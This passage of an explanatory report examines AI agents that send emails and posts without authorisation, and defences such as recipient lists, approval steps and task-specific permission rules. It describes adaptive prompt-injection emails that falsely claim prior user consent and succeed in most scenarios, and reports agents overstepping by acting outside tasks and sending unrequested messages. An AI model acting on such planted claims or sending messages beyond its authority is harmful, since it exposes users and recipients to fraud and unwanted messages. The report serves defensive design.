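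Attackers get less feedback outside a competition. Participants saw the agent's response at once, but someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never learn why an attack failed, and the stranger may notice repeated attempts. The attacker can avoid some of this by practising on another model first. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest, so practising on a weak model doesn't help much against a strong one.

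An attacker can also try many people once instead of one person many times. If a planted instruction reaches 10,000 agents and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the expected number that obey is 50. That average holds even if most of the agents run the same model and react alike, but the actual number could then be far from 50.

### Permission that an attacker can fake

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested attacks that adapt to refusals, using 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. With a fixed set of emails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised message in 0.67% of cases. When a second copy of the model wrote the emails and revised them after each refusal, for up to 45 emails per scenario, the assistant eventually sent a message in 96.7% of cases.

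The most successful of these emails also worked on other models without further changes, 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. A low failure rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who keeps trying.

The emails succeeded mainly by making false claims about what the user had already agreed to. The researchers argue, with a short proof, that better training can't fully solve this, because whether an agent should send a message often depends on facts that an incoming email can misstate.

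An agent could receive two identical copies of the travel-refund email described earlier, one truthful about the department head's approval and the other lying. It has the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p. Its chance of paying the liar is p and its chance of refusing the honest colleague is 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays 90% of the time refuses only one honest colleague in ten, but it also pays nine liars in ten.

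The mathematics is correct, but it depends on the agent being unable to tell the two cases apart. Software often could, by looking up the approval in the department's records, confirming who sent the email or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks remove the problem where they work, and they don't claim to prove that every agent will face indistinguishable cases. They expect the problem to become more common because attackers can keep inventing new claims and each check covers only some of them. That seems right for an agent that negotiates with strangers all day, but much less so for one that summarises a student's mail.

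The proof also doesn't explain most of the failures in their email test. When a user asks for a summary, the request is in the conversation, so the agent doesn't need to trust anyone else's account of it. A colleague's claim that the user said the assistant could reply might be true, but the agent can mention it in the summary and let the user decide. Llama's unrequested replies were errors of judgement that a better model or a simple rule could have avoided.

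The proof shows that the two error rates add up to 1, but not that the errors are equally bad. Delaying an honest colleague's refund until the afternoon costs them a few hours, while a payment to a fraudster may be gone for good. An agent can reasonably accept many delays to avoid one false message. The researchers would presumably reply that an agent that keeps stopping to ask is no longer fully autonomous. That is true, but most people who connect an assistant to their email don't need full autonomy.

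### What users report on Reddit

User complaints give a rough idea of what goes wrong outside the laboratory. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. A model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way the poster had not expected. Some posts described several problems, so the researchers counted 6,623 failures in all.

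The agent acted outside the task in 498 of these cases, took a consequential step without asking in 276, and exposed information in 163. None of the 23 categories is specifically about messages, and an unwanted email could belong in any of these three. The most common complaint, with 1,017 cases, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

The 498 cases are 7.5% of the reported failures. The share of all tasks in which agents act without authority is unknown, because nobody knows how many tasks these users gave their agents without complaint. People are also more likely to post about a frustrating or unusual experience, and the largest communities in the sample were mostly about coding. When the researchers checked the model that sorted the posts against human judgements, it missed about a third of the failures on average.

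Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users and showed each of them examples of five kinds of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information had encountered it, but so few people give only a very rough estimate.

Participants also tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, including when an agent took a consequential step without asking. An email is easy to miss if the agent doesn't mention it and the recipient doesn't reply, so users' reports probably leave out many unintended messages.

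The companies that run agents could produce a much better estimate, because they have records of the messages their products send. They could sample these messages at random and ask users whether they had wanted each one sent. Lim and Neo note that Anthropic and OpenAI already monitor internal use of their agents for overeager behaviour, but independent researchers can't see the data.

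## Limits on what an agent may send

An email assistant asked only for a summary can send a reply only if somebody has given it a tool for sending. Developers can train models to make fewer such mistakes, but some attacks in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues worked on several model families and covered 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours. The researchers concluded that developers must also restrict what an agent can do, so that fooling the model isn't enough to cause harm.

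### Coded limits and judgement-based checks

Ordinary software enforces a coded limit, while a judgement-based check relies on a model to decide whether an action looks acceptable. The example of the student and the class list shows that the two fail in different ways.

Suppose the student has given the software a list of addresses the agent may email. A stranger's message misleads the agent into trying to email the class mailing list. The software refuses because that address isn't on the student's list, however persuasive the stranger's message was. But if the student added the address last month to organise a study group, the software sends the message, because it checks only the address.

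A judgement-based check, in which another model compares the message with the student's request, could catch the message in that second case. The model might well flag it because summarising mail doesn't require writing to 300 people. It could also let through a real invitation to the study group. But if this model reads the stranger's email, the email can mislead it too, especially if it claims that the student has already agreed to pass something on.

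*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using code wherever a rule is enough, and a model only for decisions that depend on meaning. The checking model should see a short structured record instead of the raw email. For the student, the record might state that the request was for a summary, that the proposed action is an email to the class list, and that the idea came from a stranger's message. A model would rarely misjudge a record like that. But if a model also fills in the record, an attacker can try to mislead that model into filling it in wrongly.

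### Read-only access and drafts

An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't send anything through that connection. This suits someone who only wants summaries, but the agent can't answer a simple scheduling email or even save a draft. The limit also applies only to that connection, so a browser agent in the user's logged-in session can still open the mailbox and click Send.

An agent that can write drafts but not send them can do more than one that can only read email. Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, says a user can delete an unwanted draft with one click. It estimates in its guide that 80% of useful email work can be done without the ability to send, but gives no data. Somebody has to open and send each draft, so the agent can't finish a task overnight.

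Google's standard permission for managing Gmail drafts also covers sending them, so a user who wants an agent only to write drafts must rely on the agent's maker to withhold the send tool. Microsoft separates the two permissions, so an Outlook user can have Microsoft enforce the limit.

### Limits on recipients, volume and timing

An approved recipient list limits whom an agent can message. In Nylas' design, software checks every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields and rejects the message if any address is not on the list. This would have stopped most of AI Village's emails to strangers. Nylas estimates that most agents inside companies need fewer than 20 addresses. Its sample code also accepts whole domains, which is convenient but risky, because a student who approved the university's domain would also approve the class mailing list.

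A list of permitted recipients doesn't work when an agent has to message strangers, for example to sell a keyboard. It also doesn't stop the agent from sending a harmful message to someone on the list, as Nylas concedes. An employee's agent might well be allowed to email the chief executive, in which case the list would not have stopped the resignation letter.

A cap on the number of messages an agent may send limits how far a mistake can spread, but to be useful it has to be close to what the person normally sends. Nylas suggests 50 messages an hour, which would stop an agent stuck in a loop. That cap might never have interrupted AI Village's agents, which tried to send only about 21 emails a day in their campaign to charities and journalists.

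A sending limit also has to count readers. A class mailing list is a single address, so a message to 300 students may be counted as one email to one recipient. Software could look up the size of the list, or treat every list as over the limit unless the user has approved it. An instructor who writes to 300 students every week would find a low limit irritating and would need a way to lift it for a particular message.

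Delayed sending holds a message so that the user can cancel it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests a short countdown for actions that people can reverse. An email can't be reversed after delivery, so the countdown would have to end before the email is sent. Ten minutes would be enough for someone at a desk who gets a notification, but it would not have helped nibzard, who was asleep when his agent posted on GitHub. Holding public posts until morning would have helped him. Delay works poorly in a conversation with a buyer who is already on the way.

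A delay also lets software spot 300 queued messages and hold them all. Nylas recommends a switch that can, within ten seconds, stop an agent from sending mail while still letting it read mail. Without a delay, the switch stops only messages that haven't been sent yet.

### A separate account for the agent

An agent with its own labelled account can't impersonate its user by accident. Recipients can see that software wrote the message, and the user can suspend the account without losing access to their own. In the class-list example, if the list accepted posts only from members, as many do, it would also reject the agent's message or hold it for a moderator.

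But a labeled message can still be unwelcome, like the email to Rob Pike, or wrong, like the bad advice on Meta's forum. A separate account also makes an agent less useful, because colleagues and businesses may ignore it or insist on hearing from the user.

### Separating reading from sending

The OpenClaw design with separate agents for reading and sending follows the same logic as removing one of the three abilities behind the GitHub leaks. The sending agent gets only a structured summary, so it may lack details it needs for a good reply. If the summary has a field for free text, a planted instruction could still reach the sending agent that way.

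A stricter system called CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside, so a planted instruction can't add a step. But some requests, such as "do what Alice's email asks", can't be planned until the agent has read the email. Xiang and colleagues add that unexpected but harmless events can also make a fixed plan fail. In their example, an agent keeps trying to fetch sales figures from a web address that the company has since replaced.

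### How well people use an approval step

An approval step is the most flexible limit, because a person can judge both the recipient and the text. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents that consulted their user before acting overstepped less often, but the simulated user refused everything unauthorised, and real people are more lenient.

Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry. In August 2026, each of them supervised a simulated agent through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included morning email, an afternoon trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

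One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had sorted the actions in advance. It let 8 run and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fitted no category and ran automatically.

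| | Approved every action | Model sorted the actions | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved the public post when asked | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking overreach was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rules group and the model-sorted group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

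Most of the rules for sending and publishing only postponed the decision, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When the agent asked, nearly half of those 31 approved the public post. Even if the other four had banned sending, the post would have gone out for 15 of the 35 participants (43%), twice the share in the group asked to approve every action.

Yan's study can't establish why the rules group approved more, partly because that group saw requests only for actions its own rules had marked "ask". People who have just set up rules may assume that any request they see has already passed a filter.

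Some approvals were probably sensible. Another case of overreach was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which between 84% and 100% of those asked in each group approved. Once a user agrees to an unrequested action, the agent has permission, so it is a little harsh to count every approval as a failure. But participants in the rules group were asked 56 times to approve an action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of those requests.

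The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time, because participants also had to set them. Yan expects the rules to save more time over longer use, since people set them only once. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how much overreach they had stopped.

The day was simulated, so participants' choices had no real consequences, and no real friends or burglars saw the post about travelling. People might take more care with their own accounts, or they might take less after months of requests. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when those participants were excluded.

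### Making a bad message easy to spot

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but these did not improve people's success at stopping a bad action as much once it was visible. Participants' interviews and comments suggested that intervention depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need a decision.

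One bad detail in an otherwise plausible message, such as an extra link in a routine class reminder, can be easy to miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among 36 people supervising a coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks and remained highly confident.

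Product designers could make the important details harder to miss. An approval request could show that a message will reach 300 people, or that the user has never written to this address. Software can check both facts without analyzing the message's content. The request should also show the full text. When TechRadar's reviewer sent an email through ChatGPT, the reviewer had to click "Details" to see exactly what it would send, a step that a hurried user could easily skip.

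### Permission systems that adapt to the task

A fixed rule is often too strict for one task and too loose for another. Xiang and colleagues discuss a rule that lets an agent pay only recipients the user has named. It blocks a request to pay a bill whose details are in an email. But it allows a request to pay Joe back for flowers, even if a planted instruction on a web page has inflated the price, because the rule doesn't limit the amount.

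*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model drafts new rules for each task from the user's request, and ordinary software checks every tool call against them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow the agent only to find that email.

The email contains a request to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a work chat app. The agent now needs more permissions, so the model proposes wider rules, which someone has to approve. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the system narrows the posting rule to that recipient without asking for approval. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the attempt.

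Shi and colleagues don't trust the model to decide whether a change makes the rules looser. A solver, a program that can settle such questions by logic, compares the old and new versions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A rule change needs the user's approval unless the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never expand without approval, even if a planted instruction has misled the model that drafts the rules. It doesn't guarantee that the first set of rules was right or that the user approves wisely. The Slack rule in the example fixes the recipient but accepts any text, so the agent could still send that person something false or private.

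On AgentDojo, a widely used test, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every change that loosened the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person instead reviewed the rules and each change that loosened them, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval.

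*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes writing such rules by hand, and that a planted instruction could cause an update that loosens them. The solver prevents the second problem only if whoever approves the changes checks them carefully. Xiang and colleagues add that the usual tests rely on attacks written in advance, which makes any defence look stronger than it is, because real attackers adapt when an attempt is refused.

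### What strict protection costs

The usual tests also make defences look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so a system that forbids changes fails few extra tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require such changes. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source that the agent has to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

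| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted | 55% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and has a model review changes | 30% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

Progent stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed only 4 of the 60 tasks, down from 32. The model writing the rules had so many tools to consider that it made mistakes, which accumulated until the agent could use hardly any of the tools. The loss was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still completed 25% of the tasks. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the tasks.

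Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have failed the test. The results therefore don't show how much of the lost usefulness an approval step could restore. Li and colleagues chose older models partly because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attacks, but they report that the defences also did poorly with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5.

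Meta SecAlign had the best balance, completing 55% of the tasks while 9% of the attacks on it succeeded. It is apparently the specially trained version of Llama that often sent unrequested replies in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, so a model can resist planted instructions fairly well and still need a coded limit on sending.

These drawbacks depend on the task. Summarizing unread mail never requires sending any, so the student loses nothing if software blocks sending. Someone who asks an agent to "deal with my inbox" needs it to respond to whatever it finds, and strict rules will make that harder.

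### How Claude and ChatGPT handle sending

In August 2026, Anthropic began letting Claude send Gmail messages. 9to5Google noted that Claude could send a reply "sight-unseen" if the user chose not to require approval. In the support page it quoted, Anthropic promised that Claude would ask by default before sending each email. Anthropic's current page limits that promise to emails sent "outside Auto mode."

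In Auto mode, a judgement-based check replaces the user's approval. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions but doesn't say how often. As a checker in Yan's study, Claude Sonnet 5 referred every case of overreach to the user, but the test was a short script with no attacker. Yan also cites a stress test in which automated permission checks, including the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, missed some actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

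A user who wants to approve each email can choose Manual mode, or "Always ask" for a particular tool where that option is available. On business plans, the organisation's owners decide whether members may skip approval.

Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists separate tools for creating a draft, replying, forwarding and sending a new message. A user can therefore limit the assistant to writing drafts by switching off the last three. If the user switched off only the tool for new messages, the assistant could still forward emails and send replies, and a reply to a class-list email may go to the whole class.

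ChatGPT has a middle setting, "Allow low-risk actions", under which it approves those actions itself and may ask about or refuse the rest. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that "may" need extra review, so it doesn't promise that every email will prompt an approval request. For some personal accounts, an approval request can include an "Always allow" button. OpenAI doesn't offer this button in workspaces managed by an organisation or for actions that need additional safety review.

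In October 2026 OpenAI also connected ChatGPT to the Messages app on Macs. By default the user approves both the message and its recipients, but can choose "Always allow sending to this chat" (iClarified, 2026). The user in effect builds a list of approved recipients one conversation at a time. This permission is much narrower than the "always allow" that let Muse give out Matt Robb's address. It is riskier in a group chat, where people may join after the user has granted it. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that OpenAI expects people to keep approving each message.

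Agents that work unattended need a person they can ask for confirmation. Microsoft is testing a feature that lets an organisation name that person for its computer-using agent. Canvas avoids this need because its Agent works only while the instructor is there to approve a draft.

### The case for fewer approvals

People have limited attention for approval requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer as someone who gets tired, and argues that too many requests can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by triggering many harmless requests before the harmful one. Users also bypass requests that annoy them. In a blog post reviewing approval features, Ou found that some people had modified Claude's desktop app to skip its confirmations.

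Approvals also make an agent less useful. Shi and colleagues argue that asking about every tool call takes too much effort and defeats the purpose of having an agent. A person who has to read and approve forty routine replies may see little benefit in using one.

Yan's results give only limited support to the idea that people choose better when they have fewer choices. Participants who faced 18 requests approved 40% of the overreach, while those who faced 10 approved 46%. A session of about eleven minutes is too short to tire anyone, so these results are weak evidence about fatigue over months. But they suggest that cutting the number of requests won't by itself make people more careful with the rest.

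An agent should skip the approval requests that matter least. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the possible impact, so that simple navigation might need only a log and a later check, while a high-impact action needs a preview or approval. The agent could then read, sort and draft without interruption. Limits written in code can remove more requests. For example, a student might let the agent write freely to two project partners, only save drafts of messages to anyone else, and ask before posting to the class list. The student would then see no requests on most days, and would have more reason to look closely at one when it appeared.

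Yan suggests that software could learn such rules. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule for that person and still ask about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, and it should probably expire, since someone who approves a rule in March may have forgotten it by June.

Turning off approvals for messages, unlike turning them off for a user's own files, puts other people at risk. The user saves time, but recipients who were never asked may get a phishing link or a false warning. An employer or university has responsibilities to both the user and the recipients, which is a good reason for it to set the rule on sending instead of leaving the choice to each user.
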